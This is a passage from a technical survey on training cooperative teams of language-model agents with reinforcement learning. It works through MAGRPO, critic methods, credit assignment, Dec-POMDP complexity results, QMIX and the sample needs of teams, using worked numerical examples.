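3. The program combines every agent's first response into one joint response, every agent's second response into another, and so on. It computes one reward for each joint response.
4. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The difference is the joint response's advantage.
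5. It adjusts each agent's weights to make that agent's part of a joint response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. All agents use the same advantage.

If A⁽ᵍ⁾ is the advantage of joint response g, agent i's weights θᵢ change in the direction that increases

J(θᵢ) = (1/G) × Σ A⁽ᵍ⁾ × log πᵢ(aᵢ⁽ᵍ⁾ | hᵢ)

The program can update each agent separately because the joint policy is a product of individual policies. The logarithm of the joint policy is therefore a sum, and each agent's weights appear in only one term.

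Suppose the coding pair writes four joint responses to the prime_fib task, with these made-up rewards:

| | Helper's function | Main function | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | returns yes or no | expects yes or no | 4.0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | returns a list | expects yes or no | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | returns yes or no | expects a list | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| 4 | has a bug | does its own prime check | 3.0 | +0.5 |

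The average reward is 2.5. The update's effect on the helper can be illustrated by replacing its network with a toy policy. This policy has one adjustable score for each kind of function, and the probability of each kind is proportional to e raised to its score. The probabilities start at 50 percent for yes-or-no functions, 25 percent for lists and 25 percent for buggy functions. The two yes-or-no functions have a net advantage of +0.5, so with a step size of 1 their score rises by 0.5/4 = 0.125. The score for lists falls by 0.25, and the score for buggy functions rises by 0.125. The new probabilities are about 54, 19 and 27 percent.

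The helper is now slightly more likely to write buggy code, because its partner happened not to need the function. This error averages out over many groups. Suppose the main writer expects a yes-or-no function half the time, expects a list a quarter of the time and does its own check otherwise. If calling the buggy function earns 1 point, writing it earns 1.5 on average and writing the yes-or-no function earns 3.125, so training favors the yes-or-no function in the long run.

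The toy policy also shows how training creates a convention. If a helper that returns a list and a main function that expects one also earned 4 points together, lists could work as well as yes-or-no answers. But a list earns only 2.5 points on average while the main writer usually expects yes or no. The updates make both agents favor yes-or-no functions, which makes lists an even worse choice. If the main writer had usually expected a list at the start, the pair would probably have settled on lists.

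Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies MAGRPO as a decentralized policy gradient method with the group average as a baseline. Peshkin and colleagues published the decentralized policy gradient in 2001. MAGRPO omits GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the model's original behavior because Liu and colleagues wanted the agents to be free to change.

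### Writing code without talking

The coding pair earns points for including both functions, writing valid syntax, passing tests and using the helper's function properly, in that order. Code earns points at each step only if it has met the requirements of the earlier ones. The version of this reward in Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper adds points when the main function does substantial work of its own, and subtracts points when it calls the helper's function but ignores the result.

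They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder-3B agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, a set they built from problems that divide more naturally. Many HumanEval problems, such as finding the length of a string, leave a helper nothing to do. For comparison, they tested a single 7B model from the same family, with and without training. (7B means 7 billion parameters, which is slightly more than the pair has in total.) The table gives the percentage of tests passed, averaged over ten runs:

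| | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 64.8 | 63.4 | 1.4–1.6 |
| One 7B model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Untrained pair, writing at the same time | 42.5 | 40.1 | 1.1 |
| Untrained pair, helper writes first | 56.4 | 55.2 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Untrained pair, one round of discussion | 41.2 | 41.9 | 2.8 |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 | 1.5 |
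| Pair trained with MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 | 2.5–2.7 |

Training taught the pair to work together better. With one turn and no communication, the trained pair's test pass rate was 19 points higher than the untrained pair's on HumanEval and 31 points higher on CoopHumanEval. The trained pair even beat an untrained pair whose main writer could read the helper's function first.

Discussion helped the untrained pair very little. Each agent saw the other's first draft and revised its own, but both revised at the same time. If the helper function returns a list and the main function expects a yes-or-no value, each agent may switch to suit the other's draft, and the functions still won't match.

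Liu and colleagues found several divisions of labor in the trained pairs. Sometimes the helper's function solved the core problem and the main function added a backup in case the helper's failed. Sometimes the main function divided the problem and gave part of it to the helper. The second arrangement can be faster but leads to more errors. The main writer usually ended up in the backup role, having learned, in part, not to rely on its partner.

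In the multi-turn version, the agents received an error report and revised their code. At first this lowered their scores, because they could not yet use the reports effectively. On CoopHumanEval, they eventually learned to use them and scored higher than the one-turn pair.

### Why longer jobs need a critic

Extra turns make MAGRPO expensive. To estimate the value of a first-turn response, the program has to see how the rest of the episode goes, and it again samples several responses at the next turn to compare them with each other. The samples form a tree. With n agents, K samples at each point and H turns, Liu and colleagues show that one episode takes

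n × K × (K^H − 1) / (K − 1)

responses. For two agents this gives:

| Turns | 2 samples at each point | 4 samples at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 680 |
| 10 | 4,092 | 2,796,200 |

These samples make the estimate less noisy. If they were independent, the variance at the first turn would fall by a factor of K^H, which is 16 for two samples and four turns. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the samples usually aren't independent, because branches with the same beginning tend to have similar outcomes.

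Their 2026 paper avoids the tree by using a critic, in this case another language model. If V(h) is the critic's estimate of future reward from a history h, the advantage after each turn is

δ = r + γ × V(new history) − V(old history)

where r is the reward for that turn and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the critic expects 2.0 points at the start. The first drafts earn 1.5 points, and after reading them and the test report, the critic expects another 1.8. With no discounting, δ is 1.5 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 1.3, so the program makes the first drafts more probable without having to try out several second turns. An episode of ten turns then needs only 20 responses from the two agents.

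Liu and colleagues built two versions. CoLLM-CC has one critic that takes every agent's history as input, and CoLLM-DC gives each agent a critic that takes only that agent's history. Prediction is harder for the separate critics. If the helper has just switched from functions that return yes or no to functions that return lists, the joint critic can use the new function to lower its prediction for the next turn. The main writer's critic can only use what the helper has tended to do lately, which keeps changing during training.

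They compared the methods on two writing tasks with one turn, on CoopHumanEval with two turns, and on two building tasks in the game Minecraft with four. In one building task, two agents with different materials form letters out of blocks. In the other, they build a house while spiders attack them. The building scores measure the overlap with the required shape. All scores are percentages:

| | Summaries | Introductions | Code | Letters | House |
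|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger single model, trained with a critic | 94.7 | 95.3 | 62.5 | 49.8 | 55.9 |
| Untrained pair, writing at the same time | 22.7 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 5.9 | 46.1 |
| Pair, MAGRPO | 93.5 | 93.1 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Pair, separate critics | 95.4 | 94.1 | 59.1 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Pair, joint critic | 95.2 | 95.0 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 52.7 |

MAGRPO did about as well as the joint critic on writing and code. It did much worse on the letters, where the researchers had to use two samples at each point instead of four because of the tree. The separate critics did well on the writing tasks, but their training became unstable on code, where rewards can drop abruptly, and didn't converge in Minecraft.

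The critic reduces the number of samples needed, but not necessarily the computing time. On code, MAGRPO needed about 5,000 steps to settle and the joint critic about 2,000. But in complete training runs with similar numbers of samples, MAGRPO took 4.5 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor and the joint critic took 11.1, because the critic is a language model that also has to be trained. If each step is one sample and all samples take equally long, both methods settled after roughly two and a half hours. The critic is more worthwhile when episodes are long or when getting a reward is slow.

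Much of the improvement on the code problems came from training the models to produce more often programs they could already write. With one attempt at each problem, the MAGRPO pair solved 74.3 percent, while the untrained pair in which the main writer reads the helper's function solved 62.5 percent. With ten attempts, both pairs solved 85.3 percent. Liu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the single model they trained.

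### Keeping track of the partner

The belief-conditioned method that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026 builds on the joint critic by adding the small recurrent network described earlier, which carries a summary from turn to turn. The network learns from two extra sets of labels. One marks hidden facts about the task, such as which pillars will safely support a bridge. The other gives the kind of action the partner took, such as placing a block, scouting, communicating or doing nothing.

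Chen and colleagues tested this on six tasks with pairs of Qwen3-4B agents. In two Minecraft tasks, the agents gather resources or build a bridge from both ends. In two search tasks, each agent can read only one kind of source. In the last two, one agent can look at a phone or a file system and only the other can change it. The table gives success rates for four of the tasks and answer-matching scores for the two search tasks:

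| | Test cases | Single agent | Pair, joint critic | Pair, joint critic and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge | 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Questions in two languages | 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Questions on text and tables | 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Using a phone | 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Managing files | 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

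All the agents in the table were trained. Untrained pairs never succeeded at either Minecraft task. The belief network improved on the plain joint critic in all six tasks. This consistency is more persuasive than any single score, because some of the test sets are tiny. The bridge task, for example, has only three test maps.

The team trained with the plain joint critic did worse than a single agent on two tasks. On the file task, the editor can't list the folders, so the explorer has to send it a file's location one turn before it can move or delete the file. A single agent with both sets of tools doesn't need this handover, so splitting the work created a coordination problem that the agents had to learn to solve.

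Only the pairs had the belief network, so the last column doesn't show that a pair is better than one agent. Most of the gain on the file task came from the labels about the task. The pair reached 71.2 percent with these labels alone and 64.6 percent with only the labels about the partner. A single agent might well benefit from a network that tracks files too. The partner labels mattered more than the task labels only in the bridge task, where each agent has to build toward the other.

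The method also depends on unusually well-understood environments, because a program has to read the correct labels from the hidden state. It can do this for a simulated phone, but not for what a real user has in mind. The rewards have become elaborate, although a joint reward was supposed to simplify the designer's job. The reward for the phone task has 11 terms, including small bonuses for useful messages and penalties for answering too early.

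### Which responses to compare

GRPO works for a single model because all the responses in a group answer the same prompt, so a response that scores higher is probably better. In a team, agents with different roles get different prompts, and from the second turn on, prompts also differ between runs because they contain different earlier work.

Suppose the coding pair does two runs. After the first turn, the first run's program passes 80 percent of its tests and the second's crashes. On the second turn, the agents in the first run change nothing and score 0.8, while those in the second fix the crash and score 0.6. If the training program puts both second-turn results in one group, the average is 0.7, so it rewards the agents that changed nothing and penalizes the ones that fixed the crash.

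In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deal with this using AT-GRPO, a method that groups responses by agent and by turn. The tree in MAGRPO avoids the same mistake by comparing only responses that follow the same history, but it requires more computation. On long planning tasks, Zhao and colleagues report accuracies of 96.0 to 99.5 percent, compared with 14.0 to 47.0 percent for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. The average gains were 3.87 to 7.62 percent on coding and 9.0 to 17.93 percent on mathematics. Their software can train one shared model for all the roles or a separate model for each.

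Differences between agents can distort advantages even within a turn. For example, a team might have a repair agent that runs only when the first attempt fails. If runs with the repair agent average 0.3 and all runs average 0.7, a repair that reaches 0.5 gets a negative advantage against the overall average, even though it beats the agent's own average. Dr. MAS, a method by Feng and colleagues, therefore measures each agent's advantages against that agent's own reward statistics. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), unmodified GRPO is unstable in multi-agent settings, and this change makes training converge again.

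Small groups are also sensitive to errors in the reward. In the example with four joint responses, suppose the test server fails and gives the best program 0 points instead of 4. The average drops from 2.5 to 1.5, and the best program's advantage changes from +1.5 to −1.5. The two mismatched programs, which should have become less probable, aren't penalized. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that work on multi-agent GRPO has rarely addressed such robustness problems, and proposes a training method meant to be more stable.

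### Dividing the credit

Even with the right groups, every agent in MAGRPO gets the same advantage, so the agent that wrote the buggy helper function in the fourth joint response was rewarded for its partner's work. The joint critic doesn't fix this, because all the agents share its δ too.

MARFT, the method of Liao and colleagues discussed earlier, has agents act one after another. *Adaptive Robust Estimator* describes it as a sequential decision process that suits PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy. Agents that act in sequence can be credited separately, because a critic can make a new prediction of the reward after each one acts. Suppose the critic predicts 2.5 points at the start and only 1.0 after the helper writes the buggy function. The main writer ignores that function and the pair earns 3.0. The helper's share is then 1.0 − 2.5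 = −1.5 and the main writer's is 3.0 − 1.0 = +2.0, which divides the credit much more fairly. The drawback is that the agents can't write at the same time. The untrained coding pair took about twice as long when the helper wrote first.

Another approach in the survey uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each member of a group with its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined. For the coding pair, we could replace either function with a stock version and rerun the tests. Suppose the program scores 1 point with both stock functions, 1 with the buggy helper function and the stock main function, 3 with the stock helper function and the new main function, and 3 with both new functions. The agent that wrote the helper function adds nothing in either order and gets 0, while the agent that wrote the main function gets 2. The number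 of combinations grows from four for two agents to 256 for eight. Testing that many may be practical when each combination only means rerunning some tests, but it isn't when the other agents would have to write new responses.

A language model can also judge the contributions. Amato's introduction describes LLM-MCA, in which a language model reads a description of the environment and the record of an episode, then gives each agent a number for each step. LangMARL is an attempt to assign credit in words. The buggy helper, for example, could be told "your function rejects 2, and the program passed only because the main function didn't call it". This contains much more information than −1.5 and tells the agent what to change, but it isn't guaranteed to be right. Errors from using the group average can cancel out over thousands of samples, but a judge that always blames the helper for failed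 tests will keep misleading it.

### Would one agent have done as well?

These results are good evidence of computational fit for small teams with rewards that a program can check. Reinforcement learning on the LLM Dec-POMDP runs on ordinary research hardware, and it turns pairs of models that fail together into pairs that usually succeed. However, the models in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They worked in pairs, for at most four turns, with responses of at most 512 tokens. Both groups acknowledge that they haven't tried larger teams.

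Liu and colleagues compared their pairs with a trained single model of about the same total size, as critics of multi-agent systems would want. But they gave the single model only one turn, arguing that the two setups receive quite different feedback. On code, the pair could revise its program after seeing an error report, which the single model never received. One such report, for prime_fib, shows that 4 of 5 tests passed and quotes the failed test along with the right answer.

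When the pair and the single model each had one turn, the pair had no consistent advantage in quality. Their scores on the writing tasks were nearly equal. The trained pair scored 4 points lower than the trained single model on HumanEval and 4.5 points higher on CoopHumanEval. Extra turns raised the pair's score by 6.8 points on HumanEval and 3.8 on CoopHumanEval. If extra turns had helped the single model equally, it would have scored about 72 percent on HumanEval, compared with the pair's 68, and about 70 percent on CoopHumanEval, compared with the pair's 75. In the house task, the single model beat the pair even though it had one turn and the pair had four, partly because it didn't have to guess which spiders its partner would attack.

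The clearest benefit was speed. On the writing tasks, the trained pair finished in about 1.8 seconds, compared with about 4 for the trained single model, because the pair's two smaller models each wrote half the text at the same time. When coding took several turns, however, the pair was slower than the single model.

Chen and colleagues' comparison is less evenly matched because all their agents start from the same 4B model, which gives a pair twice as many parameters as the single agent. We therefore can't tell how much of the pair's lead on the two search tasks and the phone task comes from coordination and how much from the second model.

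The researchers also decided in advance how each team would be organized. *History Matters* (2026) points out that MAGRPO and the CoLLM methods improve what agents write once someone has chosen the agents and how their outputs fit together. That paper trains the delegation itself and suggests combining the two approaches. An orchestrator that starts helpers partway through a job has to decide both how to delegate and what to write.

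### Partners from another training run

Liu et al. and Chen et al. tested agents only with their training partners, so all their scores are self-play scores. As the Hanabi results showed, a high score with a familiar partner is weak evidence of how well an agent would do with a new one.

In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues trained the coding pair five times with each method. They could test how well the agents work with partners they weren't trained with by matching each run's helper with the main writers from the method's other four runs. This would give 20 new pairs per method and require no further training.

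The scores might fall less than they did in Hanabi. A main writer that has learned to include a backup can cope with many helpers, including ones it never trained with. The runs also don't start from random weights, so if, before this training, the main writer already tends to write code that expects a yes-or-no function, every run will probably settle on that, as the toy policy did. A harder test would use a helper from a different model family with different habits. Because MAGRPO leaves out the penalty, nothing in training keeps either agent close to habits that would work with an unfamiliar partner.

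## Which reinforcement-learning results carry over

The training methods in those experiments came from research on agents with short lists of actions. That research has also produced theorems and a long record of benchmark scores, and there is a quick argument for applying all of it to language-model teams:

1. A result holds for Dec-POMDPs.
2. A team of language-model agents is a Dec-POMDP.
3. So the result holds for the team.

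The second premise is true if "is" means that the team can be written as a Dec-POMDP. In that case, whether the argument works depends on how many Dec-POMDPs the first premise covers.

A result that holds for every Dec-POMDP also holds for any team that fits the model. The coding pair therefore has an optimal joint policy without randomness, and nobody needs an experiment to check this. Many theorems add premises that the team must also meet. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, for example, assumes that messages are free and instant.

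A worst-case result is weaker because it shows that some Dec-POMDPs are very hard, but not whether a particular team's problem is one of them.

Other results describe what particular learners did on the problems researchers happened to try, and the argument fails for these results. In the trampoline-tiger game, for example, MAPPO and QMIX usually got stuck, but several language models didn't. Liao and colleagues also point out that classical agents need a great many training samples, while pretrained language models usually train on a few dozen to a few thousand high-quality runs. In 2025, Liao and colleagues found very little research that had tried the classic multi-agent algorithms on language-model teams.

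### How hard the hardest problems are

The best-known theorem about Dec-POMDPs concerns the time needed to solve them. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) prove that, with two or more agents, deciding whether any joint policy earns at least K points on average is NEXP-complete. They assume that the input lists every transition probability, observation probability and reward in tables, and that the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

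NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. For a Dec-POMDP, the proof is a joint policy, which can be exponentially long because it needs an entry for every local history. A computer can check the policy by calculating its value. A NEXP-complete problem is among the hardest in the class.

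To show this, the researchers turn a known NEXP-complete problem, tiling a board, into a Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman gave the simpler version of the construction in 2000. The tiling problem specifies the tile types, which types may lie next to each other, and which type goes in the top left corner. On a board 1,024 squares wide, 20 binary digits identify a square, but the board has 1,048,576 squares to fill. In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, digit by digit, over 40 steps. Each agent then names a tile type for its square. The team loses a point if the two answers couldn't belong to one correct tiling, for example because the agents named different types for the same square. Since neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same complete and correct tiling.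 Finding the best joint policy therefore solves the tiling problem.

Therefore, no algorithm can answer the question for all Dec-POMDPs in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists also believe, without proof, that the worst cases take more than exponential time. The corresponding question for a single agent in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which probably makes it easier. The 2002 paper also shows that the problem is just as hard for two agents whose observations together reveal the whole state. So dividing the information between the agents makes the problem hard, even if none of it is hidden from the team.

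All these bounds give running time as a function of input length. The tables for Dec-Tiger contain 126 numbers. For the coding pair, with responses of 1,000 tokens, the reward table alone would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries for each state. Even a polynomial-time algorithm would be useless, because it would have to read the table first. In practice, people specify the problem with a task description, a test script and the program that assembles the prompts. The theorem doesn't directly cover such inputs.

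Shorter inputs don't make the general problem easy. Someone could put the tiling rules in a prompt and tell each of two language models its square. A method that found the best joint policy for every task that can be described in text, with prompts of any length, would therefore also solve the tiling problem. But most tasks aren't this hard. A competent programmer can write a perfect pair of functions for prime_fib in a few minutes. A hard worst case doesn't make a particular problem hard in practice, as Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) point out about benchmarks in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*.

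The theorem is still a good reason to distrust any claim that a training method will find the best joint policy for every team. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues note that the approximate methods of the time could guarantee a local optimum at best. These included gradient methods of the same kind as MAGRPO.

### Subtracting a baseline

A much simpler result carries over almost completely. It concerns the baseline, such as a critic's estimate, that policy-gradient methods subtract from each reward. If the baseline b is fixed before the agent responds, its average effect on the update is

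b × Σ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) = b × ∇ Σ π(a | h) = b × ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible responses a, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the agent's weights. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the rate of change of their sum is zero.

Chen and colleagues prove this for teams whose actions are whole responses. They assume that the baseline doesn't depend on the current responses, that the joint policy is a product of individual policies, and that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof holds even with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses, because their probabilities still add up to 1.

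Suppose the helper in the coding pair writes a yes-or-no function with probability 0.8, which earns 4 points, and otherwise writes a function that returns a list, which earns 3. As in the earlier toy policy, each kind of function has an adjustable score. When the helper writes the yes-or-no function, the yes-or-no score changes in proportion to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. When it writes the list function, the yes-or-no score changes in proportion to −0.8 × 3 = −2.4. The average change is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.16. Subtracting the average reward of 3.8 points from each reward turns the two changes into 0.04 and 0.64, and their average is still 0.16. But the changes now differ by 0.6 instead of 3.2, so training needs fewer samples to find which way the score should move.

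MAGRPO doesn't quite meet the first condition, because the group average includes each response's own reward. If the G responses in a group are independent, this multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, which is three quarters for groups of four, but doesn't change its direction. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The identity doesn't cover this division, which gives more weight to tasks where the rewards vary little.

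The identity concerns only the average update. An agent that almost never writes a working function will still need a great many samples before it produces one that training can reinforce.

### Splitting the advantage

The multi-agent advantage decomposition theorem, from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divides a joint action's advantage among the agents, taken in any order. Each agent's share is the change in the team's expected reward when that agent's action becomes known, given the actions of the agents before it. The shares add up to the joint advantage because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

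For example, suppose the coding pair earns 4 points if the functions match and 1.5 if they don't. The helper returns yes or no half the time and a list half the time. The main writer expects yes or no three quarters of the time. The expected reward is then 2.75. It rises to 3.375 if we know the helper returns yes or no, and falls to 2.125 if we know it returns a list.

| Helper returns | Main writer expects | Reward | Helper's share | Main writer's share | Joint advantage |
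|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | yes or no | 4.0 | +0.625 | +0.625 | +1.25 |
| yes or no | a list | 1.5 | +0.625 | −1.875 | −1.25 |
| a list | yes or no | 1.5 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −1.25 |
| a list | a list | 4.0 | −0.625 | +1.875 | +1.25 |

The paper proves the theorem for games in which every agent sees the full state. The cancellation in the proof still works if we replace the state with the joint history, so the theorem also holds for language-model teams, however many responses the agents can give.

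The paper then uses the theorem to design a training procedure that never makes the team worse. The agents update one after another, and each accounts for the earlier agents' new policies. In the example, the helper would update first. Without the limit on step size, it would switch entirely to yes-or-no functions because the main writer usually expects yes or no, which raises the expected reward to 3.375. The main writer would then always expect yes or no, which raises it to 4.

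When agents update at the same time, each bases its update on its partner's current behavior, which is about to change. In the paper's example, two agents each pick a number and the reward is the product. Agent 1's numbers average −0.25 and agent 2's average 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. If its partner stays put, agent 1 does better by raising its average, and agent 2 by lowering its average. If both move by 1, the most the example allows, the expected reward falls to about −0.56. If only agent 1 moves at first, the expected reward rises to about 0.19. Agent 2 then does better by raising its average, and moving by 1 brings the expected reward to about 0.94.

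The guarantee of steady improvement has the form

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ (Lᵢ − C × Dᵢ)

where J is the team's expected reward, Lᵢ is the average gain that agent i's update should bring, and Dᵢ measures how much the update changes agent i's probabilities in the state where they change most. An agent can always leave its policy alone, which makes its term zero, so the total never has to be negative.

A language-model team can't meet the conditions for this guarantee in practice. The procedure needs exact advantages, but a critic only estimates them. Dᵢ is a maximum over all states, so the training program would have to check every possible history, including those no agent will ever read. The constant C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest possible advantage. If that advantage is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, C is 39,600, and an update with an average gain of 0.01 is certain to help only if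 Dᵢ is below about 0.00000025. Without discounting (γ = 1), as in a short coding task, the formula for C divides by zero. The agents also need separate weights, because an update to a shared network changes every agent at once.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also introduces two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, which *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents as tractable approximations of the ideal procedure. Liao and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, updating the agents one at a time. Agents built on the same base model can each have their own small set of extra weights. They say that updating in turn ensures steady improvement, but their method uses estimated advantages and a simpler limit on step size, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. Updating in turn is still a sensible precaution, though it takes more computation.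 MAGRPO and the joint-critic methods update all the agents together, without this protection.

### Looking for the highest-valued action

Value-decomposition methods carry over worst. The best known is QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) introduced and tested on combat in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent has a network that estimates a value for each of its possible actions. During training, a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one value for the team. The mixing network has no negative weights, so raising any agent's value can't lower the team's. Each agent can then pick its own highest-valued action, and together these choices have the highest team value.

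QMIX saves a lot of computation when each agent has a short list of actions. Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions, but QMIX compares only 80 individual values to find the best one. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the journal version, points out that this saving also makes training tractable, because each update needs the highest team value at the next step.

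The time QMIX takes to find the best joint action grows in proportion to the number of agents, but also with the number of actions per agent. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains, each agent's network outputs a value for every action. If each action is a 1,000-token response, the network would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ outputs. The training program could instead compare, say, four sampled responses, but QMIX relies on finding the action with the highest value, and the best of four samples may be far from it.

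If each token is an action, the network needs only 100,000 outputs, as many as a language model has. Liao and colleagues give the update rule for this version, in which the program takes the maximum over the next token. But this version shares the problems of other token-level models, such as a reward that arrives only with the last token. QMIX is more promising when a simulator offers a fixed menu of commands.

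The second limitation remains even with a short menu. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX can't correctly represent situations in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same step, as it usually does when agents need a convention. If the helper's network gives yes-or-no functions a higher value than lists, the mixing network can't reverse that ranking when the main writer expects a list. QMIX may still learn to choose one of the matching pairs, but it will estimate the other's value incorrectly.

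### What the benchmarks required

Much of the evidence for algorithms like QMIX and MAPPO is high scores on standard benchmarks. Tessera and colleagues examined 37 benchmark scenarios to find out what agents must do to score well. They trained agents with two versions of PPO: MAPPO, which has a joint critic, and IPPO, which has a separate critic for each agent. Each version was trained with and without memory, ten times per scenario. Agents without memory react only to their current observation.

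They counted a scenario as one where agents benefit from memory if agents with memory scored significantly higher and their actions depended on the past as well as the current observation. Three other tests used mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

- Teammate information is present if one agent's history and current observation help predict another's action, beyond what the second agent's own history and observation reveal.
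- Same-step coupling is present if two agents' simultaneous actions are related in a way that their current observations don't explain.
- Influence over time is present if one agent's past helps predict another's current action, beyond what the second agent's own past reveals.

To rule out chance, the researchers repeated each measurement after shuffling the agents' actions within each episode. A property counted as present if any agent, under any of the training methods, exceeded the shuffled level. The table gives the number of scenarios with each property:

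| | Scenarios | Benefit from memory | Teammate information | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving to landmarks, signaling) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX V1 (StarCraft-style combat) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (agents share one robot body) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (cooking together) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
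| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 (43%) | 26 (70%) | 24 (65%) | 30 (81%) |

Memory helped in fewer than half of the scenarios, although the agents' actions depended measurably on the past in all 37. MPE was the only environment where every scenario had all four properties. The two versions of Overcooked show that the tests can detect a difference in design. The first version hides nothing from the agents, while the second was built to hide information that a teammate has. Teammate information was present in 20 percent of scenarios in the first version and 82 percent in the second.

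The 43 percent is only a rough estimate of how many scenarios require memory. The five Overcooked V1 scenarios can't require it, and excluding them raises the share to half. In Hanabi, the training methods failed to make good use of memory, so a better learner might benefit from it. In one MaBrax scenario, agents without memory outscored agents with it by a median of about 1,000 points across paired runs, which suggests that the networks with memory were harder to train. Tessera and colleagues stress that their tests measure the policies these algorithms learned, and that other algorithms might give different results.

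Even so, the audit means we can infer less from a high score. If agents without memory do just as well in a scenario, success there is no evidence that a team can infer hidden facts from earlier observations. If the agents' simultaneous actions are closely coupled, they may be following a fixed habit that works only with their training partners. Tessera and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that agents could succeed on many maps of the original StarCraft benchmark with a sequence of actions that did not depend on their observations. We would therefore have to establish that the original agents had an ability before asking whether it carries over to language models.

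Benchmarks for language-model teams can have the same weakness. The writing tasks last only one turn, so there are no earlier turns to remember, and in the travel-planning experiments both agents saw the whole request. Chen and colleagues' phone task is a better test because it divides reading and acting between the agents. Mutual information would be hard to estimate for free text, since the estimates get worse as the number of actions grows. The memory test would be much easier, since it only requires deleting the earlier turns from the prompts, retraining the team and comparing the scores.

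### When several agents learn faster than one

A newer theoretical result was written for language models from the start, so it doesn't have to be transferred. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask how many training samples a team needs compared with a single agent. They split a response into K segments and give each segment to a separate agent. The agents take turns, and each one sees the prompt and all the earlier segments. The analysis assumes that:

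- rewards lie between 0 and 1;
- the weights stay within a fixed range, and small changes to them cause only small changes in the probabilities;
- responses have a maximum length;
- training prompts are independent draws from one fixed source.

Let d be the effective number of weights that training can adjust in the single agent, and dᵢ the number in agent i. To get within ε of the best expected reward, with high probability, the number of samples grows roughly like this:

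| | Samples needed, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| Single agent | d / ε² |
| Team, independent segments | (largest dᵢ) / ε² |
| Team, dependent segments | K² × (sum of all dᵢ) / ε² |

If the segments are independent and the agents divide the weights equally, the team needs up to K times fewer samples than the single agent. If the segments depend on each other, two agents that each have half the weights need four times as many samples as the single agent. They need the same number only if their combined weights are a quarter of the single agent's.

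Designers could also score dependent segments as if they were independent. Su and Wu let α be the largest gap between the true reward and the separate scores. Their guarantee requires ε to be more than 2α. For example, when ε is 0.1 and α is 0.02, the team keeps its advantage if its largest agent has at most about (1 − 0.4)² = 36 percent of the single agent's weights. Three equal agents satisfy this, but two don't. For the coding pair, α would be large, because two functions that don't match could each get full marks separately.

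Tests of the theory used small artificial problems and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a 1.5B Qwen model. When the task was several unrelated questions in a row, the team needed fewer samples to learn than a single agent did. When one agent in the team did the thinking and the next wrote the solution, a single agent doing both learned faster than the team. The difference grew with the number of agents.

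The experiments support the general pattern, but the K² factor is doubtful. All three formulas are upper bounds, and a higher upper bound for teams doesn't prove that teams need more samples. If we treat the whole team as one policy whose weights come in K blocks, the single-agent bound applies to the sum of the dᵢ, without the K². Su and Wu attribute the factor to errors that grow as they pass from one agent to the next, but it may come from the method of proof. Their analysis also leaves out how a training algorithm finds good responses, which is often the main difficulty.

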